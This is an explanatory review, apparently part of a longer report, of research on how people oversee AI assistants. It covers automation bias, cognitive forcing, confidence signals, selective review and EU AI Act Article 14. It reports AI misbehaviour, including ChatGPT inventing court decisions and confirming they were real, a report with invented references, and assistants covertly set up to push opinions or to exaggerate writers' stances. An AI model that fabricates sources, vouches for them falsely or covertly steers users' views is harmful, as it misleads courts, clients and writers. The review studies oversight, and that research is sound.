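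Self-reports can also miss large changes in behaviour. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) had 40 experienced software developers build web applications with AI tools, giving half of them one hour and the other half four. They recorded every step and used a model to estimate how many steps the same work would have taken without AI. The score is the share of steps that AI saved, so a developer who took 10 steps instead of 16 would score 0.38. The average score was 0.45 with the one-hour limit and 0.31 with the four-hour limit, but the two groups rated their mental effort almost the same (3.63 and 3.56).

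The task here was programming, and mental effort is not quite the same as reliance. But Lee and colleagues' respondents also had to judge their own effort, and they may have misjudged it in a similar way.

### Does it help to know how the assistant works?

*From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people who understand a tool supervise it better. The study involved 48 people who knew little about AI writing assistants. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use one, and the other half watched a nine-minute video that also explained how it produced its suggestions. Everyone then had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a customer service job.

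Whenever participants asked for help, the assistant suggested up to five continuations. The researchers had arranged for two in every five to contain one spelling or grammar mistake, so someone choosing at random would pick a faulty suggestion 40% of the time.

Participants who had learned how the assistant worked found it easier to use, but their finished letters contained more errors for their length (a moderate effect, d = 0.67). They also accepted more faulty suggestions per word. Rismani and colleagues think these participants may have trusted the assistant too much because they felt they understood it. Alternatively, they may have concentrated on what the suggestions said and paid less attention to the spelling. In interviews, participants in both groups said they had noticed the errors.

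There are reasons to doubt the result. In a pilot with eight people, the group that knew how the system worked did better. Of the suggestions it accepted, 11% were faulty, compared with 22% in the other group. In the main experiment, 16 of the 24 people who saw the short video were native English speakers, compared with 10 of the 24 who saw the long one. Native language had no clear effect on which suggestions people accepted, but the error count for the letters also includes mistakes that participants typed themselves, which native language could have affected.

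Spelling mistakes are also easy to see and fix. Explaining how language models invent facts might still help people catch an invented fact, but this experiment did not test that. So far, there is little evidence that explaining the technology in general terms makes people better reviewers, and the physicians in Pakistan who followed planted errors had taken a 20-hour course.

### Measuring the AI's influence on a text

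Writers can adopt an AI's ideas or tone in their own words, which a count of copied sentences would miss. Welzel and Vincent looked for this influence in an experiment with 47 people, who read a short story by O. Henry and then completed an analytical writing task and a creative one. Each person had an AI suggestion for one of the two tasks.

The researchers compared every response with the AI's suggestion for that task, including the responses of people who had never seen it. This gives a baseline, because two texts about the same story will share some words anyway. For the analytical task, where the AI supplied a complete answer, the results were:

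| Similarity to the AI's answer | Had not seen it | Had seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words, as a share of all distinct words in either text | 0.104 | 0.128 |
| Grammatical structure | 0.035 | 0.061 |
| Positive or negative tone | 0.070 | 0.147 |
| Meaning | 0.670 | 0.707 |

All the increases except the one in meaning were statistically significant. In the creative task, where the AI gave only bullet points, just the match in tone increased significantly. A complete draft may therefore influence writers more than an outline, but the tasks differed in other ways, and bullet points are less similar to any finished text.

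Participants' own accounts differed from the measured results. Of the 37 who said they had used the suggestion, 22 were describing the creative task, where the measured influence was weaker. Most said the suggestion had given them direction, and only 10 mentioned wording. They may have been right about its influence on their ideas, which these measures capture poorly, and less aware of its influence on their wording.

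The measures show how far the AI influenced the writing, but that influence is not in itself over-reliance. The AI's answers were accurate, and a writer who borrows from a good answer may produce a better text. Someone still has to judge whether the influence was bad.

### Writers approve texts that misrepresent them

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, studied errors that fact-checking can't find. In their main experiment, 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs on three political questions. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote another paragraph on each question, based on the writer's rating, bullet points or full text. The researchers asked the writers to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion.

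The writers changed the AI's text only 23% of the time, and most of the changes were minor. In 63% of cases they preferred the AI's version to their own paragraph. More than 10,000 other people then read the paragraphs without knowing which ones involved AI, and rated them and their writers on scales from 0 to 100.

| Readers' impression | Average change with AI |
|---|---|
| Informative | +23.4 |
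| Optimistic | +9.6 |
| Clear | +9.5 |
| Confident | +7.8 |
| Politically extreme | +4.5 |
| Angry | −3.7 |

Readers also guessed that the writers were better educated and richer. The changes were smaller, but did not disappear, when the AI only rewrote the writer's full paragraph.

A paragraph that sounds more extreme may not always misrepresent its author. About half of the time that writers preferred the AI's version, they said it expressed their opinion better than their own had, and a clumsy writer may well sound less certain than they are. But most writers told the researchers that they did not want AI to make them seem more extreme, and then approved text that did. People find it difficult to read a paragraph about their own opinion as a stranger would. In an office, AI drafting could turn a tentative concern into a firm objection, and the sender might not notice until they get a reply.

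In a second experiment with 669 writers, some had to acknowledge a warning that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme. The warning made no reliable difference to how often they edited the AI's text or how much they liked it. Telling the AI to preserve the writer's stance didn't significantly reduce the exaggeration. Additional models trained to select less distorted text did reduce it, but writers were less willing to accept the result.

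### Can suggested wording change what the writer thinks?

AI may also influence the writer's opinion. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote without AI suggestions. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side.

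Participants whose AI assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely to argue for it as those who wrote alone, and an assistant that opposed social media had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone.

Laziness explains only part of this. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and accepted only 11.5% whole from the assistant. The effect on their writing was largest among people who finished quickly, but still clear among those who took four to six minutes to write five sentences. Few noticed the influence, and even when the assistant contradicted their own view, only 30% said that its suggestions were unbalanced.

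A larger follow-up, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University, appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Its two experiments had more than 2,500 participants and covered questions such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who saw biased suggestions moved almost half a point towards the AI's position on a five-point scale, including people who accepted none of the suggestions.

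The team tried warning people before the task and after it, but "nothing helped," co-author Mor Naaman says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. Together with Röttger and colleagues' result, this suggests that a small-print warning under the text box is a weak safeguard.

PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that the suggestions changed opinions more than the same arguments presented as a list. Seeing the arguments while writing therefore seems to have an effect beyond introducing people to good arguments they had not considered.

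For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) replayed writing sessions to 19 participants and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions. The AI's suggestions appeared when writers paused, often before they had worked out what to say. Writers then switched from searching their memory for ideas to judging whether they agreed with the one on screen. They felt in full control because they could always edit the text. Yet topics the AI suggested were more likely to appear in the finished essay, even after the researchers accounted for text the writer had accepted directly. Some of this link may run the other way, since the assistant continues the writer's text and so tends to suggest topics the writer was already approaching.

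All these assistants were designed to favour one side. An ordinary office assistant favours one side less consistently, so it probably has less effect on any one opinion. Surveys taken straight after writing also can't show how long a change in opinion lasts. Naaman told Science News that he now writes down his own thoughts before he turns to AI.

### Six court decisions that did not exist

Some failures of review become public because an outsider checks the finished document. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline in New York over a knee injury, and the airline asked the court to dismiss the claim because he had sued too late. One of the passenger's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to look for earlier decisions supporting the claim and put them in a draft reply. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed and filed the reply in March 2023 without checking the cases.

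The airline's lawyers could not find several of the decisions and told the court. When the judge asked for copies, the passenger's lawyers submitted texts that ChatGPT had also written. Schwartz had asked the chatbot whether the cases were real and its answer was yes, but six did not exist. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, and ordered them to write to their client and to the real judges whose names appeared on the invented decisions.

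Two lawyers handled the document, but LoDuca relied on Schwartz, and Schwartz relied on the tool he was supposed to be checking. A search in an ordinary legal database would have exposed the problem in minutes.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of cases around the world in which a court or tribunal has found or implied in a decision that someone relied on material invented by AI. It listed more than 500 cases by November 2025 and has grown since. It leaves out false citations that lawyers removed before filing, those that opponents raised but judges never mentioned, and those that nobody noticed. Many of the listed cases involve people who represented themselves, so no professional had reviewed the document.

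### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

A large firm and its client can also miss invented references when they review a report. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review an automated system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations, and published the report in July 2025. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited one of his colleagues with a book she had never written. He found other references to works that did not exist, and the report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

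A corrected version published that October disclosed that Deloitte had used GPT-4o for part of the work. The firm agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department said the findings and recommendations had not changed. That may be true, but the references were there so readers could check the findings.

Rudge caught the error because he knew the supposed author's field. A reviewer without that knowledge would have had to look up each reference, and would have had little reason to do so because the title was plausible and the professor was real.

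### Why these cases give no failure rate

The New York case and the Deloitte report show that professional review can fail. We can't tell from them how often it does, because the same number of public failures could come from careful or careless reviewers. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose lawyers produce 100,000 filings with AI.

| | Careful reviewers | Careless reviewers |
|---|---|---|
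| Drafts with an invented citation | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Filings in which the lawyer misses it | 1,000 (20%) | 4,000 (80%) |
| Failures that a court decision exposes | 500 (half) | 500 (one in eight) |

A database could list 500 cases whether lawyers missed most invented citations or only a few. To work out their miss rate, we would need to know how many drafts contained an invented citation and how many of the missed ones were later discovered, and nobody has counted either. Without those counts, we also can't tell whether a rising total means that lawyers are checking less carefully, that they are using AI more, or that judges have started looking for invented citations.

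Public cases are also biased towards invented citations, because an opponent can prove that a court decision doesn't exist. If an AI cites a real decision but gets its reasoning slightly wrong, the error is harder to find and easier to defend as a difference of interpretation. The same is true when a consultant's report omits a warning it should have included.

### Did government trials measure quality?

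Governments have tested office copilots on a large scale, but mostly by asking staff how much time they saved. In a cross-government trial in late 2024, the UK gave 20,000 civil servants access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, and users estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. This figure does not show whether their documents got better or worse, or whether colleagues spent time correcting them.

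The UK's Department for Business and Trade went further in its own evaluation, which covered 1,000 licences between October and December 2024. Besides surveys and interviews, it watched some staff carry out set tasks with and without Copilot and assessed the results:

| Task | Speed with Copilot | Quality and accuracy with Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising a report | Faster | Better |
| Writing an email | Very slightly faster | Better |
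| Making slides | About 7 minutes faster | Worse |
| Analysing data in a spreadsheet | Slower | Worse |

These observations involved few people and an early version of the software, so they are a poor guide to what today's copilots can do. But they show why time alone is a misleading measure. Copilot did best on the slides by that measure, yet they were less accurate and someone had to correct them. The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had made it more productive. In its survey, 22% of respondents said they had noticed the software making things up.

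## Which designs help people reject bad suggestions and keep good ones?

A design improves the balance in the break-even condition only if it gains more from raising c, the share of the AI's errors that people fix, than it loses from any fall in a, the share of its correct answers that they keep.

Researchers have tried out some designs on users, while others are still proposals:

| Design | How it works | Tested on |
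|---|---|---|
| Cognitive forcing | The user has to think before accepting a suggestion | Lay people, physicians |
| Explanations | The AI gives reasons for its suggestion | Lay people, physicians |
| Confidence signals | A score or colour rates each suggestion | Lay people, physicians |
| Source links | The user can open the evidence for a claim | Lay people, researchers |
| Selective display | The AI stays silent when it is unsure | Proposal |
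| Selective review | A person sees only the cases where review should pay | Proposal |
| Marks on uncertain passages | The draft highlights what may be wrong | Proposal |
| Blanks | The draft leaves a gap in place of a guess | Proposal |

### Answering before seeing the AI

Cognitive forcing is an interface step that makes the user think before accepting a suggestion. Doctors used similar steps long before AI, such as checklists that made them rule out a second diagnosis.

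Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time. The ordinary interfaces showed its suggestion and explanation at once. Of the three forcing designs, one made people answer before they saw the suggestion and then revise, one made them wait 30 seconds for it, and one made them click a button to see it.

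| Right ingredient found | No AI | Suggestion at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

With forcing, people found the right answer more than three times as often when the AI was wrong, though they still did much worse than people who had no AI. Over all questions, forcing made almost no difference to accuracy. Judging from the averages, people were right on about 72% of the questions the AI got right when they saw its suggestion at once, and on about 67% with forcing. This loss cancels most of the gain on the questions the AI got wrong. The AI alone would have scored 75% over all questions.

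The three forcing designs worked about equally well, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer making people answer first over making them wait briefly. A 30-second wait on each case adds 50 minutes to a day with 100 cases. People found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked an interface less tended to do better with it when the AI was wrong. A company that chose its interface by user ratings might therefore pick the one that protects people least from the AI's mistakes.

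Newer tests with clinicians are less encouraging. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians, more than a third of them final-year students, to classify 40 heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The physicians read that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half of the physicians answered before they saw the AI's label and could then change their answer.

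Answering first did not help overall. On the last ten recordings, physicians who had answered first got 52% right, compared with 65% for the others. With only 24 physicians in each group, that gap could be due to chance. Their unaided first answers stayed about as accurate, but they abandoned so many correct ones that their final answers were less accurate than their first. Their confidence in themselves fell faster than their trust in the AI. Only 6 of the 48 physicians reported afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when asked directly about changes.

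Writing down an answer first protects people only if they are willing to stand by it. An AI that is wrong ten times in a row is an extreme case, and the researchers had also mismatched the sounds and pictures in that block, but other results point the same way. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI advice about the risk of violence in psychiatry. The clinicians in Everett and colleagues' study scored no higher when they answered before seeing the AI's output.

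In office work, asking people to write the document themselves first would defeat the purpose of an AI draft. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) instead tested questions for people to answer before deciding whether to use the draft. Its 214 participants reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group identified the assumptions behind each step of the plan, another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

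The group that looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts. It did significantly better than the what-if group but not the control group, and participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful. In a further analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants, the four groups' accuracy ranked in reverse order. Tasks with planted errors also appeared easier in that analysis, although participants had done worse on them. The researchers may therefore have swapped the codes for right and wrong answers. As it stands, the experiment doesn't establish that either kind of question is better than an ordinary review.

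### When do explanations help?

Explanations may not expose errors, because a language model can give a good-sounding reason for a wrong answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which 308 Americans answered factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A chatbot gave each person four right and four wrong answers, with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

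| What came with the answer | People right when the chatbot was right | People right when the chatbot was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Links | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers, while links made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones.

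Whether links alone are the best choice depends on how often the AI is right. If people behaved the same way at other error rates, explanations alone would work better than links alone once the AI was right more than about 75% of the time, because people would keep more of its correct answers. Explanations and links together would work better than links alone above about 57%. These estimates are rough, and the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong without help.

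Some explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave were 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. When a wrong answer had a contradictory explanation, 30% of participants got the question right, compared with 17% when the explanation was consistent. An AI that writes more coherently would remove this clue without necessarily being right more often.

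*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) presents checking as a trade-off between effort and benefit. In its experiments, explanations reduced over-reliance on harder tasks, where using them was worth the effort, but helped less when they were hard to understand. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested explanations with parts deliberately left out, using tasks in which people found the shortest route through a network or corrected short texts. People over-relied less with these partial explanations than with none, but full explanations worked better still.

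In medical imaging, marking the area behind an AI's advice can make the advice easier to check, but in one experiment it seems to have encouraged agreement more than checking. The experiment, published in *Radiology* in 2024, gave 220 physicians eight chest X-rays each, with AI advice that was right for six of them. Some physicians saw a box around the relevant area, and others saw a typical X-ray of the disease that the AI had proposed. When the advice was right, physicians who saw boxes were correct 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for the others. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Physicians who saw boxes also agreed with the advice more quickly, whether it was right or wrong.

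*Fool Me Once?* (2024) compared written and visual explanations of medical images. It found that an explanation helps when it is accurate and the advice is right, or when it is visibly inaccurate and the advice is wrong. An inaccurate explanation of right advice does harm.

### Reasoning step by step or listing the options

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three formats for explanations from GPT-4. The study gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with a short description and at least one scan per case. Some radiologists had no AI, and the rest saw GPT-4's output in one of the three formats.

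| GPT-4's output | GPT-4 right | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. The last column does not support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists spot the AI's errors. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw hardly any explanation. They gained partly because they accepted more of the right diagnoses, and partly because GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned step by step. The reasoning gave no significant advantage on the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, but its advantage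 was still significant in an analysis that adjusted for whether the AI was right.

The list did worst, even though doctors learn to list alternatives to avoid fixing on one diagnosis too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, so radiologists stop considering others. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a proposal called "evaluative AI", in which software gives the evidence for and against each option and recommends none. The list's poor result is a reason for caution about this proposal, but the experiment did not test it, because the lists ranked the options.

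AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports on an August 2026 study in which Song and colleagues had ten readers diagnose 100 chest cases with help from ChatGPT. When the AI's rationale was better, readers rejected fewer right suggestions but accepted more wrong ones. In one case, the AI mistook a tumour of the lung's lining for a different cancer and described the scan persuasively, and four of five readers accepted the mistake. More expert readers accepted fewer wrong suggestions.

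Explanations may also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation, but their confidence rose. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) found the same pattern among 16 clinicians, whose confidence increased significantly while their diagnostic accuracy did not.

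### Showing how far to trust each suggestion

A confidence signal is meant to show reviewers which suggestions need checking. When the AI is 95% likely to be right, a reviewer must be 19 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one just to break even. When the AI is 60% likely to be right, the reviewer need only be 1.5 times as likely. A reviewer who can't improve the AI's answers overall may therefore still improve the doubtful ones.

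The later trial by Qazi and colleagues tested such a signal on 72 physicians. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious, deliberate errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group was also told how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark, and saw an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour with each recommendation. The rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

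The nudge was a simple addition that produced a useful gain in a randomised trial with doctors. Qazi and colleagues admitted only physicians with at least 10 hours of training on chatbots, so the nudge added something that training had not provided. But the physicians got the benchmark figure and the colours together, so we can't tell from the trial which of them helped.

Planted errors may also be unusually easy for other models to catch. The researchers wrote them into the recommendations, so there was no particular reason for the other three models to make the same mistakes. When ChatGPT makes a mistake on its own, models trained on similar material may make the same mistake and approve its answer.

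Red lights would also be less reliable if errors were rarer. If a red light appeared on 90% of faulty recommendations and 10% of sound ones, nine in ten red lights would be justified when half the recommendations were faulty, as in the trial. Only about one in three red lights would be justified if one in 20 recommendations were faulty, and physicians might learn to ignore them.

In the study by Song and colleagues, readers were more likely to handle a suggestion well when the model was more confident (odds ratio 3.82). Readers may not have used the confidence, though. If confident suggestions are usually right, someone who accepts every suggestion will do better on the confident ones. A reader's expertise had a separate effect (odds ratio 2.06).

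A system for mammograms, presented at a radiology conference in December 2026, tells radiologists when not to use the AI. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, describes its three zones: one where radiologists can rely on the AI's finding of cancer, one where they can rely on its all-clear, and one where the system advises them to use their own judgement.

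| | Unaided | Ordinary AI | AI with three zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 61.7% | 73.3% | 95% |
| Cleared women who had no cancer | 66.4% | 71.1% | 94.6% |

(Hall's summary gives the sensitivity as 93%, not 95%.) Specificity did not differ significantly. The improvements are large, but a third of the women whom unaided readers cleared had cancer, so the test set contained far more cancer than a screening clinic would see. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, says larger reader studies are still needed.

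### What if the signal itself is wrong?

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) had 126 people guess which city a photograph showed. Each person answered, saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence score, and answered again. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

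Showing people confidence scores that matched the AI's actual accuracy raised their own accuracy by 11.9 points. People shown overconfident scores accepted more wrong advice and gained only 7.2 points, while those shown underconfident scores rejected more correct advice and gained 6.5 points. Most people in the last two groups thought the scores were about right, and only 26% noticed the overconfidence.

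In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told people about the miscalibration and showed them whether each practice answer was right. About three-quarters recognised the miscalibration, but they also lost trust in the AI's answers, which were as good as before, and their results did not significantly improve. Telling people that a signal is faulty can therefore lead them to rely on the AI too little instead of too much.

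People can do better with enough practice. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants used only an AI's confidence score to predict whether it was right, with quick feedback over many rounds. They learned to correct for scores that were too high or too low, and even for scores that were higher when the AI was more likely to be wrong. This fits the re-analysis by Berger and colleagues, but doctors seldom get feedback that quickly.

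Even an accurate signal of the AI's uncertainty may not help people who can't judge the uncertain cases themselves. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores did not improve decisions, because people also struggled with the cases on which the AI was unsure. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells with an AI that displayed its uncertainty. They still agreed with its wrong answers in 12 of 30 responses. For some of those answers, the AI had misleadingly displayed low uncertainty.

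### Where should the threshold be?

The invented figures below show the possible drawbacks of lowering the threshold at which software marks a scan. They cover 10,000 mammograms, 70 of which show cancer, and assume that each flagged mammogram takes 10 seconds longer to read, about the extra time that heavily marked cases took in Nottingham.

| Threshold | Cancers flagged | Cancers not flagged | Healthy women flagged | Extra reading time |
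|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 56 | 14 | 300 | 1.0 hour |
| Medium | 63 | 7 | 1,000 | 3.0 hours |
| Low | 67 | 3 | 2,500 | 7.1 hours |

Moving from high to medium adds 100 false flags for each extra cancer flagged. Moving from medium to low adds 375.

A flagged cancer is detected only if the reader follows the flag. If 2,500 false flags tired readers so much that they dismissed a tenth of the true flags they would otherwise have followed, they would miss about 7 additional cancers, more than the 4 that the low threshold adds. With a high threshold, readers who rarely see a flag may assume that unflagged images are safe. The best threshold therefore depends partly on how readers respond to flags, so a hospital can't work it out from the software's accuracy alone.

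*Just how sure are you?* (2026) proposes selective display for diagnoses, in which the AI offers a suggestion only when its confidence passes a threshold. Clinicians would have fewer suggestions to verify and would see fewer bad ones. They would also get no help with many of the hardest cases, which is a loss if the AI's unsure suggestions are still better than the clinician's own. That may be true when the AI is much better at diagnosis than the clinician.

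### When is a review worth its cost?

The opposite approach lets the AI's output stand when it is probably right and sends only the rest to a person. The break-even condition becomes a rule for a single case once it includes the stakes and the reviewer's time. Review the case if:

(1 − p)cB > p(1 − a)D + K

p is the probability that the AI is right in this case, and a and c describe the reviewer, as before. B is the benefit of correcting a wrong answer, D is the damage from spoiling a right one, and K is the cost of the review. The left side is the expected gain, and the right side is the expected loss plus K.

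Suppose an office sends 1,000 AI-drafted letters about insurance claims each month. A wrong letter costs £200 to put right, whoever made the mistake, so B and D are both £200. A review takes four minutes of a clerk's time, which costs £2. The clerk corrects 40% of wrong letters (c = 0.40) and spoils 3% of right ones (a = 0.97). A review then saves money only if 80(1 − p) > 6p + 2, which means the letter's chance of being right (p) must be below about 91%.

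| Letters | Chance of being right | Gain from corrections | Loss from spoiled letters | Clerk's time | Net value per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 98% | £1.60 | £5.88 | £2.00 | −£6.28 |
| 200 | 90% | £8.00 | £5.40 | £2.00 | +£0.60 |
| 100 | 60% | £32.00 | £3.60 | £2.00 | +£26.40 |

Reviewing every letter would leave the office £1,636 worse off than reviewing none. Reviewing only the 300 doubtful ones would leave it £2,760 better off, and the clerk would still see 60 of the 74 wrong letters.

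With higher stakes, the rule would send nearly every case to a person. If correcting an error were worth £20,000, as it might be when the error endangered a patient, and spoiling a correct answer still cost £200, a review would be worthwhile for any answer with less than about a 99.9% chance of being right.

The value of a review also depends on whether the reviewer can correct the AI's errors in doubtful cases. If the clerk could correct only 5% of the errors in the 60% group, because those letters depend on a point of law that the clerk doesn't know either, each review would lose £1.60. Those letters should go to a lawyer instead. Routing cases by the AI's confidence alone doesn't account for what the reviewer is able to correct.

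The arithmetic behind selective review is sound, but the results can't be better than the estimates of p. If the letters rated 98% were right only 85% of the time, reviewing each one would be worth £4.90, but the rule would skip all 700. Xu and colleagues' confidence rule had this problem.

### Links, marks and blanks in drafts

A single confidence score is of little use for a long draft, because one sentence may be wrong and the other twenty right. Reviewers need help checking each claim, such as a link to its source, which can let them read one line of a patient's record instead of searching through it.

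People have to open the links, though, and in the experiment with 308 Americans, 189 never did. When the chatbot was wrong, participants who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not, though careful people may have been more likely to look. Those who opened links also spent about twice as long on each question (2.1 minutes against 1.1). When the chatbot was wrong and gave no explanation, the presence of links made people more confident, so links may reassure even people who never open them.

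*PaperTrail* (2026) tested a more detailed alternative to ordinary citations with 26 researchers. The tool matched each claim in an AI's answer to evidence in scientific papers. The researchers trusted the AI less than they did with ordinary citations, but they edited its text about as much. They valued the idea of checking each claim but were short of time, and the tool was slow and complicated.

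The text a link leads to also matters. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) describes software that picks out the passages an answer depends on. Its eight test users thought it showed the right amount of text 82% of the time. When they had no passages, or passages with too little text, they often went back to searching the document for keywords. In clinical drafts, showing the exact line of the record beside each claim would probably help, so that the doctor needn't open anything.

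Highlighting the evidence can encourage people to agree with the AI, as the boxes on X-rays did. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked AI answers in which highlights linked the reasoning to facts in the question. The highlights made checking faster but also tended to make students believe the answers. The students accepted 84% of the right answers but rejected only 55% of the wrong ones.

A draft could highlight the passages most likely to be wrong instead of pointing to evidence. *SpanUQ* (2026) presents a method for estimating uncertainty passage by passage, and warns that readers may assume someone has checked the unhighlighted passages. The danger is greatest when a model makes the same false claim every time, because methods that look for inconsistency will rate the claim as certain. Readers also need to see which words are in doubt. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration*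 cites research in which hedged wording made people accept fewer answers without improving their accuracy.

A stricter proposal is to leave a blank. If an AI drafting a reply can't find a patient's latest kidney test, it could write "your result was [check record]" instead of a plausible number. The doctor has to fill the gap before sending the reply, so the blank acts as a forcing step that takes time only where information is missing. It also avoids anchoring the doctor on a wrong number. *Is That Clear?* (2026) studies a related design, in which a chatbot asks what the user wants before it answers. Blanks would help only when the software can detect when it is guessing, and too many of them would make the draft useless.

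Links, marks and blanks apply only to what the draft contains. In the earlier example of the patient on a blood thinner, they might expose the bad advice about ibuprofen, but they would not show that the draft fails to mention her black stools. To catch that omission, software would have to go through the patient's message and show the doctor each point that the draft does not answer.

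## What do the law and the courts expect of the human reviewer?

The designs described so far are mostly optional, but European law will soon require the makers of some copilots to build them so that a person can oversee them. American law exempts some medical software from regulation if a clinician can check its advice. European data protection law gives people extra rights when nobody took a real part in a decision about them. When a reviewer misses something, a court may have to decide whether the reviewer was at fault.

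### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The main duties in the EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, such as a hospital or bank, which uses it. Article 14 covers human oversight. The July 2026 amendments, which are included in the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, did not change this article.

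Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems, with suitable interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in proper use and in foreseeable misuse. Accepting every suggestion unread is arguably a foreseeable misuse. Paragraph 3 ties the amount of oversight to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build safeguards into the product, specify steps for the deployer to take, or do both.

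Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The examples in the last column do not come from the Act.

| Clause | The overseer must be able to | Example for a radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Know which cancers it tends to miss, and notice if its scores shift after an update |
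| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that an unmarked mammogram may show a cancer |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know that a score of 10 out of 10 does not mean cancer is certain |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Clear a woman despite a mark |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system safely | Switch off the software and carry on reading |

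Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. No such rule applies to diagnoses or job applications.

Clause (b) is unusual in naming a psychological tendency, but it requires only that overseers be able to stay aware of it. Awareness may not help much, since the physicians in Pakistan followed planted errors despite their training. Clause (a) may also expect too much, because few physicians in Schlicker and colleagues' experiment noticed that their AI was getting worse.

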